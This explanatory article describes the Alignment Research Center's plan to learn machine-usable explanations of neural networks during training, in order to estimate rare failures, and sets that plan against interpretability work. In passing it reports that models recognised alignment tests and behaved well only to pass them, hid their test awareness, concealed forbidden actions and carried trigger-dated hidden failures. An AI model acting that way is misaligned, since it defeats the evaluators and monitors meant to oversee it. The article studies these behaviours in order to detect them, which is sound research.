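# Learning explanations of neural networks during training instead of discovering them afterward

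## What a heuristic explanation of a neural network is

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of keeping AI systems aligned with human intent, proposes to build a mathematical explanation of a neural network's behavior while the network trains, by automated search and at a computing cost comparable to that of the training. Nobody would need to be able to read the explanation, because an algorithm would take it as input and use it to estimate how the network behaves, including how often it fails in ways too rare for testing to catch. (The nonprofit has no connection with the ARC-AGI benchmark, a set of puzzles for testing AI systems.)

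A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. The largest models have trillions of them. Training starts from random values. A program runs the network on examples and scores the outputs with a loss function, which is lower for better outputs. It then calculates whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss, shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats the process. This procedure is called gradient descent. The developers choose the examples, the loss function and the general layout of the network, but they do not write the computation that ends up in the weights, so training leaves them with a working network and no explanation of why it works.

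Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, illustrates the gap in *Returning to ARC* (2026). Anyone can give a language model randomly generated mathematics problems and count how many it solves. Nobody can derive that rate from the way the model works, as a number theorist can estimate how often a random number is prime. Christiano describes ARC's proposal as resting on two bets: that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which is a form of what the mathematician Timothy Gowers calls the no-coincidence principle, and that finding explanations for neural networks is tractable. He thinks it very likely that the explanations exist. He puts the odds that finding them is not much harder than finding the behavior itself at less than even. ARC had already picked out the finding of explanations as the likely main technical risk in *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*

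ARC came to study explanations through a problem that *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates with a story about a diamond. An AI system guards the diamond in a vault full of cameras and machinery. The system includes a model that predicts what the cameras will show after any sequence of actions, and the system carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences keep the diamond safe, but others let a thief take it while tampered cameras still show a diamond. To predict that video correctly, the model must represent the tampering somewhere in its computation. In this sense it "knows" about the theft, even though nothing in the video reveals it.

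One remedy is to train an add-on to the model, a "reporter", to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, using cases simple enough for people to check. But two quite different reporters would get the same score in this training. One translates the model's internal representation into plain answers, and the other predicts what a person would conclude from watching the video. Their answers differ only when the tampering is good enough to fool people. ARC therefore looked for a method that takes account of how the model arrives at its output.

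### Explanations as inputs to an estimator

ARC uses "explanation" to mean a formal object, usually written π, that a program takes as input. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) introduces the idea by comparison with mathematical proof. A proof verifier is a program that takes a statement and a candidate proof and returns "true", "false" or no verdict. The paper's heuristic estimator takes a statement, or a quantity such as an average, along with any number of arguments about it, and always returns a best guess, even when there are no arguments. It accepts several arguments at once because each may change the guess, whereas a single valid proof settles its question. An explanation is *heuristic* when it supports such an estimate without guaranteeing it.

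For a neural network, the estimator uses the weights and the explanation to estimate a quantity such as the network's average output over some range of inputs. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) allows the explanation to be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a person. The explanation, which ARC also calls "advice", might list which internal quantities vary together, because checking every pair would take the estimator too long.

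A circuit with three inputs is enough to show such advice at work. Let x1, x2 and x3 each be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the circuit compute

(x1 AND x2) AND (x2 AND x3),

where AND gives 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. An estimator without an explanation can go through the circuit gate by gate. Each bracket equals 1 with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, so the whole circuit should output 1 with probability 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. But x2 sits in both brackets. Whenever the left bracket is 1, x2 is already 1, and the right bracket then depends only on x3, which has an even chance. The true probability is 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, twice the first estimate.

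The same correction in the language of statistics, with A and B for the two brackets, is

E[AB] = E[A]·E[B] + Cov(A, B) = 1/16 + 1/16 = 1/8.

E stands for the average, and the covariance Cov(A, B) measures how much A and B rise and fall together. The only explanation needed to correct the estimate is that the brackets share x2. Ignoring a shared input can also make an estimate too high. Christiano, Neyman and Xu describe a circuit that outputs 1 when exactly one of two intermediate values is 1. Each value is 1 with probability 3/8, so multiplying probabilities gate by gate gives 30/64, or about 0.47. The true figure is 1/4, because the two values share an input and tend to agree.

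Multiplying the brackets as if they were unrelated is an instance of the *presumption of independence*. If we know nothing about how two quantities X and Y are related, our default estimate of E[XY] is E[X]·E[Y]. Mathematicians used this rule long before ARC adopted it, and the 2022 paper credits Terence Tao with stating it in nearly the same form. ARC wants a general version that a program can apply, with a precise account of how the default estimate should change when someone points out a connection between the quantities.

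The change can be drastic, as an example with prime numbers shows. A random number up to N is prime with probability of about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. If whether x is prime were independent of whether x + 1 is prime, there would be about N/(ln N)² pairs of consecutive primes up to N, and infinitely many in all. Noticing that one of any two consecutive numbers is even reduces the estimate to a single pair, 2 and 3. For x and x + 2, which can both be odd, the known corrections raise the estimate by about 30%, and the corrected figure appears to agree with actual counts.

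No discovery of this sort can overturn a valid proof, because a proof has to exclude every correlation that might spoil its conclusion, including ones nobody has thought of. A heuristic estimate accounts only for the structure found so far, which makes it much easier to produce but leaves it open to revision, or what philosophers call "defeasible". The presumption gave probability 1 to there being infinitely many consecutive prime pairs, which shows that even a very confident estimate does not allow for structure the search has missed.

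ARC accepts this weakness because it regards proof as too strict a standard for large networks. *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* points out that a proof about a network must put a worst-case bound on every interaction between the network's parts, even the incidental ones, and that these bounds loosen the final guarantee. The post draws on a study in which Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others proved lower bounds on the accuracy of a small language-model-style network that they had trained on an algorithmic task. Checking every possible input gave the tightest bound but made the proof very long, and shorter proofs gave weaker bounds. ARC then wrote a heuristic explanation of the same network that approximated the error terms instead of bounding them, and its estimates came much closer to the true accuracy. The network was tiny, though,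 and the comparison is a little unfair to the proofs because their bounds are guaranteed and the estimates are not.

Another drawback of revisability is that a correct argument can make an estimate worse. Suppose we know only that A, B and C are each either +1 or −1, so we estimate A + B + C as 0. A proof that A = 1 moves the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, and the proof has moved the estimate further from it. Christiano, Neyman and Xu expect this of any estimator, however good, and add that a person who picks arguments to mislead will usually succeed. How the search picks its arguments therefore matters as much as whether each argument is sound.

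ARC does not yet have a full definition of the estimator either. The 2022 paper lists six properties that a reasonable estimator should have, including that the estimate of a sum equals the sum of the estimates and that irrelevant arguments don't change the estimate. At the time, no known estimator had all six. The paper's own candidate for circuits, which takes advice about which correlations to track, often returned "probabilities" below 0 or above 1. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) reports a good deal of progress since then on particular estimation problems. For example, ARC now has an estimator for the average output of multilayer perceptrons (simple layered networks) with random weights. It uses cumulant propagation, which carries averages, covariances and higher-order correlations through the network layer by layer. According to the same post, ARC still lacks a good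 way of encoding structure in general, and its current best guess is that the advice should be some kind of compressed description of the network.

### What an explanation saves

The ordinary way to estimate how often a network does something is sampling: run it on random inputs and count. This works well for common behavior and badly for rare behavior. ARC's post on sampling imagines a detector that examines a model's output and reports a catastrophe only if three separate conditions all hold. Each condition holds with probability one in a million. If they are independent, a catastrophe has probability

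10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Someone who treats the model and detector as a sealed box needs roughly 10¹⁸ samples to arrive at this figure, since that is how many runs it takes on average to see one catastrophe. At a billion runs a second the job would last about 32 years. Someone who has the explanation, namely that the detector combines three independent conditions, can measure each condition separately with about a million samples and multiply. That takes about 3 million samples, or three thousandths of a second at the same speed. (A million samples turn up only about one hit per condition, so the result would be rough. But greater precision multiplies the cost of both methods alike.)

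This reduction in sampling depends entirely on the three conditions being independent. If two of them always held together, for the same sort of reason that x2 linked the two brackets, the true probability would be 10⁻¹², a million times higher than the estimate, and 3 million samples of the separate conditions would not reveal the error. A useful explanation must therefore include the connections that matter as well as the parts. ARC calls the example simplistic and expects real networks to contain structure far more complicated than three conditions joined by "and". It also doesn't expect such large reductions everywhere. Its general conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is only that an estimator with a suitable explanation does at least as well as sampling for the same amount of computation.

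### Surprise accounting

An automated search needs a score that tells a good explanation from a bad one. ARC's proposed score is surprise accounting. It borrows its unit from information theory, in which an event of probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise: one bit for a fair coin that lands heads, ten bits for ten heads in a row. The formula is

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

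The surprise of the explanation counts the things in it that just happened to work out, which is roughly its number of free parameters. The surprise given the explanation measures how unlikely the behavior would still be to occur by chance, once we accept the explanation. A lower sum of the two means a better explanation. Vagueness raises the sum because it leaves most of the behavior unexplained, and padding raises it because each extra detail adds bits.

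ARC's post on surprise accounting applies the formula to a circuit with eight inputs. The inputs feed an upper and a lower half, both made of AND and OR gates with scattered NOT gates, and a final gate joins the halves. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 2⁸ = 256 settings of the inputs. Without an explanation, each output could as easily have been FALSE, so the surprise is 256 bits.

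An observer might start by noting that the final gate is an OR. Stating this takes 1 bit, because the gate could have been an AND. An OR gate outputs TRUE on three quarters of random inputs, so the surprise of each output falls from 1 bit to log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits, and the total falls to about 107 bits.

The NOT gates also follow a pattern. At the inputs, wherever one half has a NOT gate, the other has a plain wire in the corresponding position. In every later layer, the two halves match. There are 15 pairs of corresponding positions in total, so the pattern takes 15 bits to specify. It makes the two halves disagree slightly more often than chance, which raises the probability of TRUE from 0.75 to 0.78125.

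In the last pattern, each AND in the upper half is paired with an OR in the lower half, and each OR with an AND. There are seven pairs of gates, so this takes 7 bits to specify. By De Morgan's laws, the patterns together make the lower half the exact negation of the upper half. Any statement joined by OR to its own negation is true, so no surprise is left.

| Contents of the explanation | Bits in the explanation | Bits remaining | Total |
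|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| As above, plus the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| As above, plus the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The circuit was made by choosing the upper half at random and copying it in negated form, so barring a coincidence, there is no further structure to find. ARC suggests a general test, which is to compare the total surprise with the amount of optimization that went into producing the behavior. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. The best explanation in this example is also a proof, but in other cases it may not be. For a circuit that computes a cryptographic hash, a function designed to scramble its input beyond recognition, ARC would not expect to improve on treating the output as random. If a network has memorized a set of facts, a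 table of those facts is a good enough explanation unless another one has a lower total surprise.

The third row of the table shows why automating the search for explanations could be hard. The pattern of NOT gates takes 15 bits to specify and lowers the total by less than a tenth of a bit, yet the drop to 23 bits depends on it. A search that kept only changes with a clear immediate benefit could easily have discarded it. ARC plans to write down a general form of explanation with adjustable parameters and use gradient descent to lower the total surprise. This would happen while the network trains, so that the explanation can reflect how training shaped the weights. The post leaves out many details of how and why this would work. In the circuit example, a person found each pattern and decided how many bits to count for it, and a program would need a rule for doing both.

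### What the explanations are for

ARC wants to use explanations to estimate the probability of rare failures. Training mostly rewards good average performance, which can leave the chance of a rare and very harmful output almost uncontrolled, as ARC notes in *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*. Searching for inputs that trigger such an output may also fail, because there are so many possible inputs. In the talk *Low probability estimation* (2025), Jacob Hilton of ARC gives the example of a model that behaves well until it infers that the year is 2032. To trigger the failure, testers would have to forge convincing documents from 2032. An estimator might instead identify three neurons that would cause the bad behavior if they all fired together, even if nobody knew what input would make them do so. Developers could then train the model to lower the estimated probability without ever having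 seen the failure.

ARC also wants to use explanations to flag behavior that arises for an unusual reason. In the vault, a diamond normally appears on camera because light bounces off a diamond that has stayed where it was. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes finding the explanation that covers the normal cases, then checking whether it still applies whenever a new prediction shows a diamond. If a thief swaps the diamond for a perfect copy between two frames, the video stays the same but the explanation no longer applies. This use is much less developed than the estimation of rare failures. According to ARC's 2026 overview, nobody has yet turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and ARC has mostly set it aside while working on explaining why models achieve a low loss.

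## Why explanations found by people after training are argued not to scale

Estimating rare failures and flagging unusual behavior both require an explanation of the network. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability already look for such explanations by trying to work out, from a trained network's weights and internal activity, what algorithm it runs. ARC doubts that these post-hoc explanations can keep up with the networks, and gives three arguments, about size, speed and human comprehension. The arguments rest on different assumptions, so one can fail even if the others hold.

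The size argument is about how large an explanation might be. The Alignment Research Center uses the example of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with 175 billion parameters. Explaining even a simple fact about the model, such as a correlation between the words "happy" and "smile", might take as many parameters as the model itself has. A computer could search for an explanation that large, but no person could understand it. Reading one parameter a second, day and night, would take about 5,500 years, and the largest models are now more than ten times the size of GPT-3. If 5,500 people shared the reading, they could finish in a year, but none of them would know how the parts fit together. In the three-input circuit, the naive estimate was wrong because two brackets shared an input. Two people who each read one bracket would have missed the shared input unless they told each other what they had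 read.

This argument assumes the explanation can't be compressed. ARC offers 175 billion parameters as a hopeful upper limit on its length, and some large objects have short explanations. For example, 23 bits were enough to explain the circuit with 256 TRUE outputs. If a language model's behavior could be explained in a few thousand pages, a team of people could read them.

The speed argument allows that people could understand any given network if they had enough time. ARC's 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge argues that gradient descent can outpace human science, so that a model comes to rely on things no scientist has yet worked out. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano argues that when a computation in mathematics has produced a surprising result, people have eventually explained it in essentially every case. But people found and explained those phenomena by hand, and gradient descent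 now finds much more complex ones. Christiano also doubts that there will be much time, because he expects that if current safety methods break down, efforts to delay AI development will gain months or years, probably not decades.

The comprehension argument would apply even to a small network and a patient reader. Most explanations might make no sense to anybody, so ARC expects finding one that people can understand to be "a significantly higher bar" than finding any explanation. Suppose a single neuron were active whenever a model represented a person in front of a camera. Finding that neuron would be most of the work of explaining why the model predicts images of faces, whether the explanation was for a person or an algorithm. If the model instead spreads this representation over thousands of neurons in a complicated way, an algorithm can use the complicated function as it is, but a person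 also needs some way to make sense of it.

ARC qualifies this argument in two ways. First, its own goal could be harder in one respect, because an explanation that satisfies a researcher may not be a formally valid input to an estimator. Second, ARC expects most obstacles to its plan to be obstacles for interpretability in general. The difficulties human researchers face therefore don't clearly support ARC's proposal, since an automated search may also face them.

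### Networks small enough to read

ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny networks for testing whether size is the only thing that makes networks hard for people to explain. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, and each has learned one of four simple tasks. The task ARC has studied longest is finding the position of the second-largest number in a sequence.

The networks for this task are recurrent, which means that they read the numbers one at a time and update a small set of hidden values, or neurons, after each:

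h(t+1) = ReLU(W₁·h(t) + W₂·x(t))

Here x(t) is the next number, h(t) holds the current hidden values, W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. After the network processes the last number, a third table of weights turns the hidden values into a score for each position, and the position with the highest score is the network's answer. A network with d hidden neurons and a sequence of n numbers has d + d² + nd parameters.

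ARC counts such a network as explained when someone can deduce its accuracy from its weights at least as well as they could measure it by sampling with the same amount of computation. It reserves "full understanding" for explanations that also pass the stricter test of surprise accounting.

| Hidden neurons | Numbers in sequence | Parameters | Accuracy | ARC's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | Full understanding |
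| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | Roughly matches sampling; more or less full understanding |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | Five neurons described; no adequate estimate |

With only two numbers in the sequence, the second-largest is the smaller one. The 10-parameter network gives its answer through the difference between its two scores, which is positive for one position and negative for the other. If we draw the possible inputs as points (x₀, x₁) on a plane, the plane divides into six wedges that meet at the origin, and within each wedge the difference has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, with both coefficients positive. In four of the wedges the coefficients are unequal, but in a direction that still gives the right answer. Mistakes can occur only in the two wedges along the line x₀ = x₁, where the two coefficients agree to about one part in 2¹¹, or 2,048. The network's dividing line is therefore slightly tilted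 from the correct one. The two slivers between the lines have a combined angle of about 1/2,048 of a radian, out of 2π radians in a full turn, so

error rate ≈ 1/(2π × 2¹¹) ≈ 1/13,000.

This is very close to the measured error rate and took only a handful of operations to calculate, whereas sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate. ARC counts about 40 bits of surprise in the explanation: 14 for the signs and rough sizes of the weights, 4 for the unequal coefficients and 22 for the two near-equalities. It considers this total a plausible match for the optimization that produced the network. ARC also used the analysis to write better weights by hand, which make the network calculate x₁ − x₀ exactly and never err.

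However, checking every wedge is close to brute force, and the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. Even for the 32-parameter network, ARC had to use approximate symmetries among the weights to limit the number of checks. Its estimates were then about as efficient as sampling, and a version with handmade weights reached 99.99% accuracy.

With 432 parameters there are too many regions to check, so ARC looked for neurons with recognizable functions. One neuron roughly tracks the largest number seen before the latest one (or zero, if all have been negative). Another tracks how much the latest number raises that maximum. Three more build on these two. One holds the current maximum minus the latest number, and each of the other two holds the same quantity with one earlier number left out of the maximum. This is useful because leaving out a number changes the maximum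 only if that number was the largest, in which case the new maximum is the second-largest. Using this principle, ARC built a network by hand that reaches 99% accuracy.

But the handmade network has 22 hidden neurons and the trained one has 16, so the trained network cannot be a copy of it, and ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to handmade ones. Most of the 11 neurons that ARC has not described are densely connected to the others. The small errors in ARC's descriptions also matter more as the neurons become more complex. ARC has openly challenged others to estimate this network's accuracy as well as sampling does with the same amount of computation. To rule out lucky guesses, a method has to do well on average over many copies of the network with noise added to their weights.

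GPT-3 has about 400 million times as many parameters as this network, which has 432, so ARC's researchers cannot have been stopped by the amount they had to read. Their failure fits the comprehension argument better, because they could describe only the parts that did something simple. This failure doesn't show that an automated search would get further. ARC says it would consider it a major research breakthrough to produce a mechanistic estimate competitive with sampling for this network or most of the larger ones in the collection. It thinks the solution will have to be mainly algorithmic, and it treats the analysis by hand as a warm-up.

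### The price of a short proof

ARC's standard is unusually strict, and one could object that five well-described neurons already amount to a good deal of understanding. With funding from ARC, Jason Gross, Agrawal and colleagues found a different way to measure an explanation's value, which they describe in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They turn an understanding of a network into a proof of its accuracy, then see how short the proof is and how much accuracy it guarantees. ARC later compared these proofs with its own heuristic estimates.

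The researchers trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, from different random starting points. Each network takes four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. Their average accuracy was 99.92%. The researchers analyzed the inner workings of one network, then checked that the others use the same simple method. An attention step gives larger numbers much more weight, multiplying the weight by about 3.4 for each increase of 1. The network then copies the number with the most weight.

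The team derived 102 proof strategies from this account. Each is a calculation that takes a network's weights and returns an accuracy the network is guaranteed to reach. The length of a proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in this calculation. Because the accuracy must be guaranteed, the calculation has to assume the worst case for every unexplained part of the network.

| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy guaranteed |
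|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every possible input | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Also treat sufficiently small numbers as a group and assume the worst of them | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same, without a refinement for adding up two sources of error | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 34.9% |

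The second strategy works because, mathematically, if these networks are right on certain simple sequences, they must also be right on the more varied ones. It makes the proof about 4 million times shorter and loses less than five percentage points of accuracy. The third strategy makes the proof a further 16 times shorter but loses another 25 points.

The refinement missing from the last row shows how a little understanding can pay off. Suppose that we want a lower limit for f(x, y) + g(y, z) without trying every combination of x, y and z. Finding the minimum of f and the minimum of g separately is cheap, but it may use one value of y for f and another for g, which cannot happen in the real network. If we know that g depends mainly on y, we can move its average over z, written ḡ(y), into the first term:

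min [f(x, y) + g(y, z)] ≥ min [f(x, y) + ḡ(y)] + min [g(y, z) − ḡ(y)]

The second term is now small, so any difference between the two values of y matters much less. This adjustment doubled the guarantee from about 35% to 70% with roughly the same resources.

Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs generally drew on more understanding of the network. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was tighter when the simplified account was closer to what the network did. The method therefore works better when people understand the network better, at least in a toy setting. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a paper on how to judge mechanistic interpretability, presents compact proofs as a way to grade explanations from any source for both accuracy and simplicity. The networks Gross and colleagues studied have about 8,300 parameters each, nearly 20 times as many as the one ARC failed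 to explain, yet people found the algorithm, so parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to explain.

The experiments also revealed a problem that more understanding may not solve. The attention step multiplies several tables of weights together, and the researchers tried to shorten the proof by replacing each table with a much simpler one. Each replacement introduced only a small error, and in the real network these errors mostly did not accumulate. But a proof has to cover the case where they combine in the worst way, so the resulting limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, which made the guarantee worthless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, human-readable reason why such errors stay small, and they suggest replacing worst-case proofs with heuristic estimates of the kind ARC proposes. If they are right, part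 of any complete explanation will be statistical detail that nobody can summarize, as one would expect from the comprehension argument. They offer this as speculation, though, and their evidence comes from single-layer networks.

### Interpretability of large models

Researchers do not know of any comparably simple account of a large language model, and two of the leading teams have stopped making a complete one their main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that their team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to work directly useful for safety. Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026). The team used to aim to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing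 how these interact. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety either immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Lindsey reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, but much of the case for the change is that some problems are urgent. Newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so developers who read it may catch less. Models have also carried out real cyberattacks and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and somebody has to investigate why. A team could reasonably make this change for these reasons even if it thought full understanding was possible in the long run, so the two announcements are weaker evidence for ARC's view than they may seem.

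Sparse autoencoders, a tool many researchers had relied on, provide more direct evidence. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features", which people then try to label. Researchers can test how much it leaves out by putting the rewritten activity back into the model and measuring how much worse the model performs. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that doing this at just one layer usually made a language model predict text no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. By that estimate, even perfect labels for the features would have missed much of what the model had learned.

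In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI startup Goodfire who had helped establish the view that networks are tangled, argued that the field had given up too early on interpreting networks' own neurons. The classic evidence of tangling was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers concluded that networks store unrelated concepts in the same neuron to save space, and that a tool like the sparse autoencoder is needed to separate them. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* instead attributes the tangling to ordinary flaws in that model's design and weak tools for studying it. With later improvements to the design, he finds that 99–100% of the neurons in the model's last layer are easy to interpret, whereas he and his colleagues had once found almost none that were.

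In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons in a language model interpretable, by its most generous measure. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a model with about 32 billion parameters, he now estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive and negative sides of a neuron, counted separately) have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters. He calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how much weak activity the audit includes.

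Goodfire's work also bears on the size argument. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a pseudonymous post about that work, highlights the finding that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of model raises the loss by only 2.9%. If so few neurons matter on any one input, an explanation of the model's behavior on that input could be far smaller than the model. The post also notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the techniques apply to models whose designs are secret.

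Other researchers were less impressed. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, according to Newsroom America's report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post* (2026). ARC's Jacob Hilton wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the top models. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports that Nanda also disputes Cammarata's claim.

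Hilton's figure and Cammarata's measure different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. A neuron's label describes when the neuron tends to be active. An explanation in ARC's sense has to support an estimate of how often the whole network succeeds or fails, which requires knowing how thousands of neurons interact and what happens to the small errors in each description. In the 432-parameter network, ARC had accurate formulas for five of the 16 neurons and still could not estimate the network's accuracy. Labels for 90% of the neurons in a language model would be a great advance on 2023 and could give an automated search a much better place to start, but they would not yet show whether the model does something disastrous once in a billion runs.

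### The case for readable explanations

Even so, an incomplete explanation can be useful if people can read it. When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behavior fell to 0%. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the interpretability team traced this to the model recognizing the tests and behaving well in order to pass. The researchers identified a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to this awareness and subtracted it, and the rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8%. They understood that direction well enough to remove it, even though they had no complete theory of the model.

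*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested individual neurons for similar purposes. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. They could steer a model's behavior about as well as trained methods, and they helped an auditor uncover hidden behaviors. ARC's arguments concern complete explanations, so none of this conflicts with them. It does weaken the case for putting most resources into a complete explanation now, especially since Christiano himself gives ARC only about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete.

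A more serious challenge to the size and speed arguments is that AI systems can help explain networks after training. Shone and Dunlap chose some of their neurons with the help of an agent based on Anthropic's model Claude, and Cammarata wants to run experiments on a scale that only large numbers of agents could manage. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) also automates the writing of explanations. Its method trains two copies of a language model together. One turns a snapshot of the model's internal activity into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. The training gives higher rewards for more accurate reconstructions.

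The descriptions grew more informative during training. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. In another experiment, AI agents with access to these descriptions were better at working out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model than agents without them. Lindsey reports that tools of this kind now form the basis of monitors Anthropic uses in production, but are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defense. One reason for caution is that the training rewards only reconstruction and does not directly require a description to be faithful to the model, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their audit findings by other methods.

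These methods greatly weaken the size argument, because an AI system can get through 175 billion parameters without needing 5,500 years. They also weaken the speed argument, as long as interpretability research by AI systems keeps pace with AI capabilities. Christiano is not confident that it will. In *Returning to ARC* he worries that conceptual research by AI systems may remain "slop" tuned for short-term performance, and that people may be unable to understand AI solutions quickly enough to use them. But ARC is also counting on AI labor, and is hiring someone to automate as much of its own research as possible.

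The argument about human comprehension still holds, because a description that people can read is still a short summary of a very large object. One could instead let AI systems search a finished network for explanations that nobody has to read. This would differ from ARC's proposal mainly in when the search begins. The timing could still matter, since the structure of a finished network may be hidden in a way that no efficient search of its weights could undo.

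If people don't have to be able to read an explanation, however, it could be as large and unreadable as the model, leaving them with two opaque objects instead of one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, traces many of the risks of generative AI to its opacity. Some tasks also need explanations in words. Lindsey mentions a growing need to tell the public why a model misbehaved, and a file of 175 billion numbers would not help with that.

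For estimating risk, ARC can reply that people need to trust only the estimator, a general algorithm they could study once and apply to many networks. People already rely on proof checkers without reading every proof. Unlike a proof checker, however, an estimator does not guarantee correct results. Developers could check its estimates of common behavior by sampling, but not its estimate of a failure that occurs once in 10¹⁸ runs. They would have to decide whether its accuracy on common events was reason enough to trust its estimate of a rare one.

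## The proposal stated precisely

Since 2022, ARC has suggested searching for an explanation of a neural network while training it. At first it could not say how good the explanation had to be. It settled on a standard in 2025 and in 2026 gave a fuller account of what the explanation should cover and how developers would use it.

### The 2022 suggestion

In the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) post on whether model behaviors can be explained efficiently, Christiano proposed searching for a model and an explanation of its behavior in parallel. The proposal addressed the second of three steps in ARC's plan at the time: define formally what counts as an explanation, find explanations for a model's important behaviors, and check whether a particular instance of a behavior happens because of its explanation.

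He reasoned that a formal definition of an explanation, with a program to check candidates against it, would turn finding explanations into a search problem with an easily computed score. Training is also such a problem, so similar methods might work for both. His key conjecture was that finding an explanation is no harder than finding the model and running it. He called this plausible, but his main evidence was that ARC had not yet found a clear counterexample.

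In this version, an explanation had to be specific enough to distinguish between different causes of the same prediction, such as a genuine camera image and a tampered one. But the post set no standard for how accurate an estimate based on the explanation had to be. ARC acknowledged in 2025 that it had lacked a benchmark for deciding when its estimates were good enough.

### Sampling as the benchmark

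ARC uses sampling as its benchmark under the matching sampling principle. Hilton's intuition is that sampling is a blind search, so someone who knows how the network works and uses that knowledge to choose what to check should do at least as well.

ARC illustrates the idea with a circuit that takes 100 input bits and outputs 0 or 1. Multiplying probabilities gate by gate gives an estimated average output of 0.5, but the true average is about 0.49. Around 10,000 random samples are enough to detect the gap. How a mechanistic estimator accounts for the gap depends on its cause. If several gates share inputs, as in the three-input circuit, the explanation can include this fact, and the estimator can use it to correct its figure without running the circuit.

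But perhaps only the first 10 bits affect the output, and the circuit outputs 1 for about 502 of their 1,024 settings, with no deeper reason for that count. The explanation then contains only the fact that the other 90 bits don't matter, and the estimator uses its time to run the 1,024 cases.

If the estimator had time to check only 512 cases, it would count how many of them give 1 and assume that half of the unchecked cases do too. If the outputs behave like coin flips, its typical error is about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for 512 random samples. The gain is modest because most of what remains unknown has no structure to exploit. This is why ARC conjectures only that its estimators can match sampling in general, although it expects them to do much better on trained networks.

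### The train-and-explain version

In its basic form, the principle is that a suitable explanation exists, which is of little practical use if nobody can find it. The train-and-explain version also requires an algorithm that finds the explanation.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| M | The architecture, or general layout, of the network |
| s | The random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples |
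| T | The training algorithm, which turns s into weights: θ = T(s) |
| E | The explaining algorithm, which turns the same s into an explanation: π = E(s) |
| c | A randomly chosen question about the network (ARC's word is "context") |
| x | The random input over which the question asks for an average |
| A(θ, c) | The true answer: the network's average output over all x, for the question c |
| V(θ, c) | The variance of the output, meaning its average squared distance from A(θ, c) |
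| ε | The tolerance: a smaller value demands more accuracy and allows more time |
| G | The estimator, which takes θ, π, c and ε and returns an estimate of A(θ, c) |

The conjecture is that for every architecture M there is an estimator G such that, for every training algorithm T, there is an explaining algorithm E with

Time(E) ≤ O(Time(T)),

and such that, for every ε greater than zero,

1. G runs in time O(Time(M)/ε²), where Time(M) is the time for one run of the network;
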